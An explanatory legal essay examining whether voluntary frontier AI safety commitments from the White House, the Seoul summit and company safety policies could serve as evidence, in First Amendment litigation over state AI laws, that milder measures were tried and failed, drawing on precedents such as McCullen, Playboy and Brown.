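# Voluntary frontier AI commitments as evidence that less restrictive measures were tried and failed

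## The legal test and the three sets of promises

Voluntary frontier AI commitments are safety promises that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) have made to governments or published themselves without being legally required to. The best known are the 2023 White House commitments, the commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote.

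People mostly argue about whether companies keep these promises and whether the promises make anyone safer. The promises may also matter as evidence in court. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and when a law burdens speech, a judge may require the government to prove that a milder measure would not have worked. If a state orders AI developers to do what they had already promised to do, the promises look like a milder measure that the country has already tried. Whether they failed, and whether a judge would care, is open to dispute.

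### Does an AI law burden speech at all?

The promises become evidence only if a court first finds that the law restricts or compels speech. That finding is fairly easy for laws that make companies publish information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) starts from the rule that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. The dispute over these laws is about which test applies.

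Laws that regulate the model itself (compulsory safety tests, limits on training, a licence before release) are much harder to classify. Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that they should be treated as speech regulation. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which he thinks courts will mostly treat as instructions with middling protection, from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A language model's weights encode a huge body of human speech, and people chose what went into that body and how much each part counts. Because the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling and curating other people's speech is itself expressive, Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or release of language models must survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional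 test.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein object that no human writes the weights or can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take nearly the opposite view from Paradis and expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but not weights. They also think a government licence for releasing models would probably stand even if the First Amendment did apply, because a licensing scheme can include procedural safeguards for the developer.

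Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output is also disputed. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because companies make editorial choices when they train a model. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that view.

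Courts would therefore still have to decide whether a licensing law regulates speech or only conduct. If the state won on that question, the promises would be irrelevant, because a government that regulates only conduct doesn't have to prove that it tried voluntary measures first.

### Three tests, and what each demands about alternatives

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that single out speech by its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly drawn, and has no less restrictive alternative that would work. A challenger need only point to a plausible alternative, and the government must then prove that it would be less effective. Laws seldom survive this test, which also applies well outside ordinary politics. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Tallman (2026) applied it for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals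 court that covers California. The law in that case protected workers who skip meetings about their employer's political or religious opinions, and strict scrutiny applied because the law depended on the topic of the meeting.

Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. It applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content. A version from *Central Hudson* (1980) applies to most regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising. The government must still show a substantial interest that the law directly advances. It need not have chosen the least restrictive measure available, but the law can't burden substantially more speech than necessary. A government can still lose if it ignored obvious, less restrictive tools, as Massachusetts did in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014).

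The lightest test comes from *Zauderer* (1985) and covers compelled disclosures in commerce. The state may require a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The state must show that the requirement meets these conditions, but it does not have to rule out other means, so evidence that the promises failed would add little to its case.

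Much therefore depends on which test a judge applies, and for disclosure laws that choice has become hard to predict. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace this unpredictability to 2018, when the Supreme Court declined to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, reasoning that abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit has since applied strict scrutiny to required reports on social media moderation and on the risks that online services pose to children. Yet in 2019 it upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation under *Zauderer*.

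The most important ruling for AI is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November 2026 on two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court treated a company's figures for its own emissions and purchased energy as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and left the duty to report them in place. It applied strict scrutiny to the risk reports because they require predictions and value judgments on a contested subject, and it found that SB 261 probably fails. One reason, also given in National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*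 (2026), was that California could have encouraged companies to disclose voluntarily.

That sentence would be very useful to an AI developer's lawyers, but it has limits. The panel was ruling on a preliminary injunction and did not finally decide the merits. It also split two to one, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The dissenter, Judge Bennett, would have gone further against the state by blocking all of SB 253.

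A published AI safety framework falls between the two climate statutes. When a developer states which tests it runs and what it does with the results, it is reporting facts about its own operations. When it says how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe, it is making a prediction, and critics of a mandate will say the prediction is ideological. Defenders can cite the Ninth Circuit's social media decision, which suggested that a state could make platforms disclose the moderation policies they already have. By that reasoning, a law that makes a developer publish its existing rules is easier to defend than one that makes it write an assessment of risk.

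### Who promised what, and when

| Promises | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
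| Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic |
| Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | OpenAI |
| Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind |

The White House commitments are eight promises grouped under safety, security and trust. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) identifies the main ones as testing models for security, protecting model weights as core intellectual property, watermarking AI-generated sound and images, and publishing reports on what a system can and cannot do. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) calls the commitments non-binding.

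The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced, are narrower but in one respect stronger. Each company promised to publish a framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

In a company safety policy, a developer publishes its own rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's policy sorts models into levels loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with stricter security at each higher level. OpenAI's rates a model's capability in areas such as cyberattack and ties deployment to the rating. Google DeepMind's defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A company can meet much of its Seoul pledge by publishing such a policy, but all three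 companies had published theirs before the summit opened. The table gives the dates of the first versions, which the companies have since rewritten.

The lists also differ in ways that would matter in a lawsuit. Apple joined the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed at Seoul but never joined the White House commitments, and it has since sued two states over their AI laws. A state defending a statute against xAI therefore couldn't argue that the company broke a White House promise.

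### The laws that might need this evidence

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers began registering with the state in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* ("New York tightens control over AI"). Illinois has SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they cover much of what the companies had promised.

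Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports on a bipartisan draft, released in June 2026, that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development. The First Amendment would apply to a federal statute just as it does to a state one. A future law may go beyond disclosure and require outside testing or government approval before release. If a court held that such a mandate burdened speech, its defenders would have to explain more fully than defenders of a disclosure law why milder alternatives were not enough.

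No free-speech suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have reached a court by December 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has sued over SB 315. The closest case is xAI's challenge to another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A district judge refused to block that law, and xAI appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company at the hearing on 18 November (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*) and had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes lawyers and advocates who think xAI will probably lose but warn that a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

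Two other suits are easy to confuse with a challenge to the frontier laws. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that xAI had sued Colorado over a law on the use of AI in decisions such as those about jobs and housing. Colorado has since replaced that law with a narrower one. In November the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring a warning label on social media, according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*.

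### Three ways to read the promises

Defenders of a mandate can argue that voluntary promises were tried and failed. The government must prove that a milder measure would not work, and asking companies to behave well is about the mildest measure there is. The country has been asking since July 2023, and companies have broken their word. To win with this argument, a state must also show that the broken promises left in place the danger that the law addresses. A company that publishes a system card (the document reporting a new model's capabilities, tests and risks) three weeks late has broken a promise, but a judge may wonder whether anyone was less safe as a result. The argument fits a disclosure law well because companies had promised to disclose, but it fits a licensing law badly. No company promised to wait for a government's permission, and a challenger could say that the state should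 first try a disclosure law, which is milder than a licence.

Those who challenge a mandate can answer that the promises were working and deserved more time. Nonnecke (2023) made an early case for them in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*. She argued that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could use the documents that companies produced under the commitments to hold them to account. She also argued that promises would yield more openness sooner than a statute stuck in litigation, since compulsory disclosure might fall to a First Amendment challenge, as a Maryland law on online political advertisements had. She conceded that companies have strong financial reasons to make their own reports flattering. Her case was a forecast, because the commitments were only ten days old when she published it. But the challenger doesn't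 have to prove that the forecast came true. The government has the burden of proof, and under strict scrutiny a record that leaves real doubt about whether the promises were working should count against it. The challenger can add that prosecuting a company for breaking its published word is milder than compelling it to make new statements.

The promises may also be irrelevant, because a private promise is not a government measure. On this view, a court asks what else the *state* could have done, such as enforcing its existing laws, running a public information campaign or offering subsidies. Whether the promises of companies like Anthropic and Meta worked would then help neither the state nor the challenger. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) weakens this position, because the Supreme Court counted the video game industry's own rating scheme against a California law. The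 climate ruling also makes the distinction less clear, since encouraging voluntary disclosure is something a government does even though the disclosure is private. The White House commitments fit that description fairly well. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House fact sheet for the July 2023 announcement, the administration says that it "secured" them and promises an executive order and legislation to follow. A safety policy that a company wrote for itself is further from anything the government did. A judge could also reasonably ask whether a state may rely on the failure of commitments it did not seek, since the federal government requested them in 2023, while the governments that have legislated are California, New York and Illinois.

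## Court decisions on whether milder measures had been tried

A state that defended an AI mandate by arguing that the companies' promises had failed would be making an argument courts have heard before. In cases about abortion clinics, cable television, telemarketing and TikTok, governments have argued that milder measures did not work, and California told the Supreme Court that the video game industry's own rating scheme did not give parents enough help. No court appears to have ruled on the AI promises, so these cases are the best guide to the evidence a judge would want.

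### Massachusetts and the abortion clinics

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts defended a law that made it a crime to stand within 35 feet of the entrance or driveway of an abortion clinic. The state argued that it had tried less restrictive measures and that they had failed, but it lost in the Supreme Court.

Massachusetts first tried a milder law. A 2000 statute barred people within 18 feet of clinic entrances from coming within six feet of someone, without consent, to protest, counsel or hand over a leaflet. In 2007 a Boston police captain told legislators that his officers had made about five arrests at the city's Planned Parenthood clinic and that the few prosecutions had failed. The attorney general, Martha Coakley, called the six-foot rule unenforceable and played a video of protesters apparently breaking it. The legislature replaced the rule with a 35-foot zone.

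Eleanor McCullen, who stood outside the Boston clinic and tried to talk women out of having abortions, sued with several others. The Court found that the law did not single out any subject or viewpoint, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for the state to meet, but Massachusetts still lost.

Massachusetts's lawyers had told the Court, "We have tried other approaches, but they do not work." But the state could not name one prosecution under its other laws in at least 17 years, and the latest injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Massachusetts had not shown that it seriously tried the milder tools it already had, or that it considered what worked elsewhere. About a dozen states had laws similar to the federal statute against blocking clinics, and New York City had made it a crime to follow and harass people within 15 feet of a clinic.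 The state's evidence of crowding came mostly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, while the 35-foot zone applied across the state.

State officials had gathered plenty of evidence to persuade legislators, including the video, and the police captain had said that his officers knew all the regulars outside the Boston clinic. Roberts saw no reason why officials who could document obstruction for a hearing could not document it for a prosecution. If a state had extensive evidence of broken AI promises, a challenger would likewise ask why the attorney general hadn't used it to sue the companies for deceiving the public. The state might have a good answer if the promises were too vague to support such a suit. It could not defend its law just by saying that a statute is easier to enforce, because Roberts accepted that fixed zones would make police work easier and held that this was not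 enough.

Massachusetts relied on *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), which upheld a ban on soliciting votes and handing out campaign material within 100 feet of polling places. Roberts distinguished the two cases by how visible the wrongdoing was. At the polls, intimidation and fraud are hard to detect, laws against intimidating voters caught only the most blatant attempts, and state law generally kept police away. Outside the clinics, the police were already watching, and obstruction was "anything but subtle".

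Lawmakers could use this contrast to defend an AI mandate. Much of what a frontier developer promises to do happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see which tests it ran, how well it guards its model weights, or what it did when a test went badly. A state could argue that enforcement after the fact would miss most breaches, as it would have at the polls. The argument wouldn't work for a late or missing system card, which anyone can notice. *Burson* also rested partly on a long tradition of restricting what people do near ballot boxes, and AI regulation has no such tradition.

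### An opt-out that hardly anyone used

Massachusetts had barely used the milder measures available to it. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), by contrast, a milder measure had been in effect nationwide for more than a year, and the federal government had data showing that few people used it.

Cable companies scrambled adult channels for households that hadn't paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through, a fault known as signal bleed. Congress passed two provisions about this in 1996. The milder one required cable operators to block any channel, free of charge, for a household that asked. The stricter one required them either to block adult channels completely for non-subscribers or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the restricted hours, which also kept Playboy from reaching willing viewers before 10 p.m., when households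 had watched 30 to 50 per cent of adult programming.

A court order temporarily kept the government from enforcing the stricter provision, so only the opt-out was in effect. A survey of cable operators found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers asked for blocking between March 1996 and May 1997, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Justice Kennedy conceded that the public had greeted the opt-out with "a collective yawn". Despite this evidence, the Court declined, by five votes to four, to conclude that the opt-out had failed.

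Kennedy reasoned that low take-up had three possible explanations. Blocking might not work, because of technical or other limits, parents might not have known they could ask for it, or signal bleed might have bothered very few people. Only the first would have justified the stricter law. The trial court had found the evidence equally consistent with the first and third, and it could not tell whether parents had received enough notice. Kennedy called this at best a draw and wrote that "the tie goes to free expression".

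The government objected that the trial court had compared the law with a hypothetical alternative, a better-advertised opt-out that had never been tried. Kennedy replied that the government had to prove the better-advertised version would not work. This is probably the most difficult passage in these cases for anyone relying on the failure of the AI commitments. A developer's lawyers could describe an improved set of commitments, with clear wording, deadlines and an independent body to check them. The state would then have to show that the improved version would fail too, and evidence about the original commitments might not be enough.

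Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the two provisions treated a household that did nothing differently. Under the opt-out, it kept receiving whatever the cable company sent, while under the stricter rule it had to ask for adult channels to receive them. Voluntary AI commitments also depend on someone acting, since a developer that does nothing to keep a promise faces no automatic consequence. But the majority rejected Breyer's argument, and Kennedy wrote that it was no answer to say that a voluntary scheme requires people to act or may not work perfectly every time.

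Four years later, in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a private product, filtering software that parents could install at home. The challenged law threatened fines of $50,000 and six months in prison for posting material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes. The challengers offered filters as their main alternative. The government argued that filters were not a real alternative because Congress could not make parents use them. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress could encourage people to use filters, had already given schools and libraries strong incentives to do so, and could promote the software's development.

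After *Ashcroft*, private AI promises may be relevant even though no government made them. A state can publicise companies' promises, reward companies that keep them and favour those companies when it buys software. A challenger could propose such a programme as the milder measure, and the promises would be evidence of whether it would work.

The Court also said that a judge should ask whether the law is the least restrictive of the measures that would work. The judge should not ask whether the law adds something useful to the existing rules, because almost any restriction could pass that test. The government must also do more than show that the alternative has flaws. Under strict scrutiny, a state could therefore not defend an AI mandate just by arguing that a legal duty would improve on voluntary promises. It would need evidence of how far the promises fall short of what the mandate would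 achieve.

### The video game industry's ratings

Of the milder measures in these cases, the video game industry's rating scheme most resembles the AI commitments, because the companies ran it themselves and no statute required it. The industry's Entertainment Software Rating Board gives each game an age rating, including M for players of 17 and over. A trade association encouraged shops to sell M-rated games to minors only with a parent's consent. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000.

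In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Scalia, writing for five justices of the Supreme Court, applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that the law helped parents control what their children played. Scalia answered that the industry's voluntary rating scheme already did much of that, citing a 2009 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report that found the game industry did better than the film and music industries at restricting children's access to mature products in shops. He wrote that filling the remaining "modest gap" could hardly be a compelling interest.

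Breyer, dissenting again, noted that the same FTC report showed that about 20 per cent of under-17s could still buy M-rated games. Scalia replied in a footnote that some gap in compliance is unavoidable. He gave the example of selling alcohol to minors, which has long been illegal, though a 2005 study suggested that about 18 per cent of retailers still did it. He added that the government does not have a compelling interest in closing every percentage point of such a gap.

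Scalia used the alcohol figure to compare the voluntary scheme with the results of an actual law, which people also break. By that standard, a state could not show that voluntary AI commitments had failed just by showing that developers had broken a fifth of them. It would also have to estimate how often developers would break a statute with the same requirements. Defenders of a mandate can reasonably reply that a handful of large companies with lawyers and regulators watching them would obey a law far more reliably than thousands of shop assistants do, but that is a prediction, and the state would need evidence to support it.

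Breyer thought that the ratings had "serious enforcement gaps". When California passed its law, nearly 70 per cent of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy M-rated games. The share had since fallen to 20 per cent overall, but it was still nearly 50 per cent at one large chain. He also expected the industry to slip back, particularly because the Court had just weakened its reason to police itself. His point about incentives fits the AI promises well. The White House announced them in 2023 together with plans for legislation, and companies may keep such promises better while a law seems likely. If so, their good behaviour now is weak evidence of how they would behave after a court strikes the law down. Only Breyer made this argument in *Brown*, and no other justice joined his dissent.

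Apart from the ratings, California also lost because it could not show that violent games cause harm. It argued that a legislature may make a predictive judgment from competing studies, but Scalia replied that this is allowed only under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". This could matter more to an AI mandate than the companies' voluntary commitments, since the worst harms that lawmakers want to prevent have not happened. Justice Alito, joined by Roberts, agreed that the law should be struck down but thought the majority was too confident. He wrote that courts should be cautious with new technology and should not hastily dismiss legislators' judgment about it. A state defending an AI law would quote him, though he was not writing for the Court.

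The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, had considered the same rating scheme five years earlier in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006). Illinois had restricted the sale of sexually explicit games to minors and required shops to put a large "18" sticker on those games, post signs about the industry's ratings and hand out brochures explaining them. The court struck down all of these rules. It reasoned in part that Illinois could have run a campaign to make parents more aware of the ratings, and nothing in the record convinced the judges that this would work less well than the restrictions. The court also refused to treat the sticker like a factual label, because whether a game is sexually explicit is a matter of opinion.

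*Blagojevich* binds the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to Illinois's SB 315, so it deserves attention despite its age. A developer could argue that Illinois should have publicised the companies' promises and their record of keeping them before it imposed duties of its own. Illinois could answer that ordinary people can't control a frontier model the way parents control which games come into the house, so knowing that a developer skipped a test wouldn't let them protect themselves from the result.

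### Cases that governments won

In *Mainstream Marketing Services v. FTC* (2004), telemarketers challenged the national do-not-call registry, which lets people block most sales calls by listing their number once. They said a milder system already existed under earlier federal rules, which required each company to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call again. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the registry under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech.

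The court gave weight to the failure of the company lists in that decision. The FTC had concluded after years of experience that the lists didn't protect people. A household had to make the same request to every company that called, many companies ignored the requests, and people had no easy way to check whether a company had taken them off its calling list. The judges accepted those findings and gave at least as much weight to the registry's design, which stops calls only to people who have said they don't want them.

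*Mainstream Marketing*, the do-not-call case, gives some support to defenders of an AI mandate, but it isn't quite a precedent for them. It shows that a government can win by documenting how companies behaved under a milder regime. In that case, however, the law already required companies to keep their own do-not-call lists, and federal agencies had supervised the lists for about a decade before the government adopted a stronger rule. A state that went from no rule at all to licensing model releases would lack that kind of evidence. The case would therefore be most useful to a state that passed a disclosure law, documented companies evading it and then sought a stronger rule.

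TikTok's case came closer to testing a promise. A 2024 federal law barred the app from the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok had spent years negotiating a security agreement with the government. Under the version it proposed in August 2022, a separate American subsidiary would have held American users' data, the software company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's source code, and the government could have had the service suspended for certain breaches. TikTok said it had already begun to carry out much of this voluntarily, and it argued that the agreement was a less restrictive alternative to a forced sale.

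In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, assumed without deciding that strict scrutiny applied, and upheld the law. Officials had concluded that the agreement would still let some American data reach ByteDance in China. They doubted that they could monitor such a large operation closely enough to catch a breach, and they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. The court accepted those judgments. ByteDance's good faith would have mattered much less if officials could have checked compliance easily.

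The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 under a less demanding standard, intermediate scrutiny. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and relied on the government's interest in keeping data on about 170 million American users from China. TikTok put forward several alternatives, including the security agreement, but the Court held that the government had latitude to choose a different solution. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the judgment, noted that Congress and the president had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok before they settled on a forced sale.

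The TikTok ruling could be very useful to a defender of an AI mandate. The government won because it had examined a detailed proposal, explained what was wrong with it and shown why it could not rely on the company's word. It did not have to prove that TikTok had broken the agreement, which had never taken effect. A state could try to make the same case against a developer's published safety policy, but it should expect less deference. The judges were reviewing a national security decision by Congress and the president about a company that a foreign adversary could control, and the Supreme Court stressed how narrow its ruling was. California officials who distrusted a San Francisco company would probably need to point to something the company had done.

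The level of scrutiny was important to another government victory, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes many pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that voluntary filtering software had helped to defeat the earlier federal law in *Ashcroft*. Filters were still available in 2025, but this time the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a milder alternative does not by itself defeat a law. Texas therefore did not have to prove that filters had failed. The majority applied the lighter test because minors have no right to see the material, so an AI developer would say that the decision has little to do with system cards.

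### Whether a government must try alternatives or only consider them

The appeals courts have had to decide whether *McCullen* requires a government to try milder measures before it restricts speech, or lets it study them and explain why they wouldn't work. The opinion is ambiguous because Roberts faulted Massachusetts for not seriously using the tools it had, and in the next sentence for not showing that it had considered methods used elsewhere.

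The Fourth Circuit began with the strict reading. In *Reynolds v. Middleton* (2015), a man who begged on road medians challenged a Virginia county's ban on standing there to solicit, sell things or hand out leaflets. The court wrote that the county had to prove it "actually tried other methods to address the problem" and sent the case back so the parties could produce evidence.

In *Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh* (2016), which concerned a 15-foot zone around clinics, the Third Circuit held that a government had to show either that it had tried substantially milder measures and they had failed, or that it had closely examined them and ruled them out for good reason. The court revived the lawsuit because, on the facts alleged, Pittsburgh had done neither. In a 2019 appeal, it upheld the ordinance after interpreting it as not covering quiet one-to-one conversations. Because the ordinance as interpreted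 restricted so little speech, the city no longer had to show that it had considered the alternatives.

By 2020 the Fourth Circuit was using similar language. In *Billups v. City of Charleston*, it struck down a rule requiring tour guides to pass an exam and obtain a licence before leading paid tours. The court said that a government must show that it tried *or considered* less restrictive alternatives and that they were inadequate. Charleston lost whether or not considering alternatives was enough, because it could not produce evidence that milder options would fall short. The case is far removed from frontier AI, but it did concern a licensing requirement, and the court would not accept the city's own belief that a licence was necessary.

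A state probably does not have to wait for voluntary AI commitments to fail before it legislates, at least under intermediate scrutiny, but it does have to show that someone seriously considered them. A legislature that held hearings on the commitments, compared them with the bill and recorded why they were inadequate would be in a much better position than one whose lawyers first raised the point after the state was sued. Both decisions come from regional courts, and neither binds judges in California, New York or Illinois. The Ninth Circuit may indicate its own view when it decides *X.AI v. Bonta*, the appeal over California's training-data law.

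### Questions for a claim that the promises failed

A judge who followed these cases would be likely to press a state on five points.

1. Who tried the milder measure? Massachusetts was judged on its own efforts, but private companies made the AI promises. After *Brown*, a challenger can count a successful industry scheme against a law. It doesn't follow that a state can count an unsuccessful one in the law's favour, because the milder measure might be something that the state could have done to support the scheme, as Illinois could have advertised the game ratings. A state that never publicised the AI promises, and never asked a company to account for them, would be open to this objection.

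2. How seriously did they run it? Seventeen years without a prosecution destroyed the Massachusetts claim, and doubts about whether parents had received enough notice hurt the government in *Playboy*. With the AI promises, a half-hearted effort could be the fault of the same companies that are suing. They would be arguing that the voluntary approach never had a fair trial because they neglected it. None of these cases decides whether a developer can do that, but a judge might well have little patience with it. The argument would be stronger from a company that kept its promises, or from one that never made any.

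3. Who measured the result, and when? In *Playboy* a government expert estimated that 39 million homes, with 29.5 million children, could receive signal bleed. Nobody had checked the estimate with a survey or a field test, and the trial court discounted it. The evidence that has impressed judges came from official bodies with a method. The FTC's reports supported the game industry in *Brown*. In *Ashcroft* a commission that Congress itself had set up scored filters at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, and two kinds of age check at 5.9 and 5.5. Old evidence is a problem as well. The trial court's findings in *Ashcroft* were five years old when the Supreme Court ruled, and the justices called this a serious flaw in a case about the internet and sent it back for an update. In *Brown* the Court judged the industry on its 2009 results, although California had legislated in 2005, when the results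 were far worse. Frontier AI changes faster than either, and a company that has just been sued has every reason to start keeping its promises.

4. How large is the remaining gap? A 20 per cent failure rate was tolerable in *Brown*, where each sale did little harm by itself. The count may be a poor measure for frontier AI. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and if fifteen kept them, the sixteenth could still release the one model that causes a disaster. A state should make that argument explicitly, because a judge who simply counts broken promises may find the gap modest. The developer would answer that the state must then prove that such a disaster is a real danger, and under strict scrutiny *Brown* makes that difficult.

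5. Could someone have strengthened it? Kennedy suggested in *Playboy* that if cable operators were slow to block channels, Congress could fine them. The scheme that defeated the stricter law was thus voluntary for parents but compulsory for the companies. Applied to AI, the strengthened version of a promise could be a law that makes developers publish a safety policy and follow it. A state defending a disclosure law like SB 53 could say that its statute *is* the strengthened version. A state could not say the same of a licensing law.

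## What the promises say, and who asked for them

A state that claims a promise failed must first show what the company promised. The White House and Seoul texts are a few pages each, and lawyers on both sides would read them closely.

### The eight White House commitments

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists all the commitments that seven companies accepted in July 2023. Each commitment has a heading and a paragraph of detail, and the verbs in the headings vary considerably in strength.

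| Subject | Operative words | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | "Commit to" internal and external red-teaming | Covers every major public release in scope, and risks such as weapons, cyberattack, self-copying and bias |
| 2. Sharing information | "Work toward" | Set up or join a forum for safety standards |
| 3. Security | "Invest in" safeguards for unreleased model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insider threats |
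| 4. Outside reports of flaws | "Incent" | Offer bounties, contests or prizes |
| 5. Marking AI content | "Develop and deploy" mechanisms | Covers sound and images only |
| 6. Public reports | "Publicly report" capabilities and limits | Covers every significant public release in scope, and includes the safety tests |
| 7. Research on social harms | "Prioritize" | Bias, privacy and the protection of children |
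| 8. Society's great challenges | "Develop and deploy" frontier AI | Climate, cancer, cyber threats and education |

The promises to red-team, or attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to publish reports would help a state most, because a court could decide whether a company did either for a given model. It would be much harder to prove that a company failed to "prioritize" a field of research.

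Even the firmer promises leave room for argument. The reporting commitment has no deadline, so a company that publishes a system card weeks after a release could argue that it kept its promise. A company may also withhold test results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The watermarking promise covers only systems introduced after a company has developed a watermark, and the companies set no date for developing one.

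The scope clause matters more than any of these details. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, these promises cover nearly every flagship model released since. If it means the time of each release, they don't cover a model slightly weaker than a rival's best. The examples favour the first reading, though a developer's lawyers would argue for the second.

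Eight more companies accepted a different wording two months later, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Their promises cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so they still apply to a company well behind the leaders. The September text is looser in other ways. Companies need to test for the listed risks only where those risks are relevant to the model, and they may red-team and share information in ways that respect their contracts. A state that accused both Google and Nvidia of skipping a test would therefore need to prove slightly different things against each.

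No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. O'Brien and Miller noted in a July 2023 news report that the companies had accepted some outside oversight, but without any detail on who would audit them or hold them accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of any way to monitor the commitments a key design flaw and add that voluntary measures carry no penalties.

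A state would use this to explain why the promises were bound to fail. A developer would answer that the government ran an experiment without measuring the result, so it can't now say what the result was. The developer could also cite Wang and colleagues' suggestion that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment. In *Playboy*, Justice Kennedy required the government to rule out this kind of improved alternative.

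### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Unlike the White House reporting promise, this one had a deadline, so anyone can tell whether a company met it.

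The companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds for intolerable risk and to give examples of situations that would cross them. They also agreed to set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold, including going ahead only if they judged that the remaining risk was below it. The promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" applies only "in the extreme", when a company can't bring the risk below the threshold.

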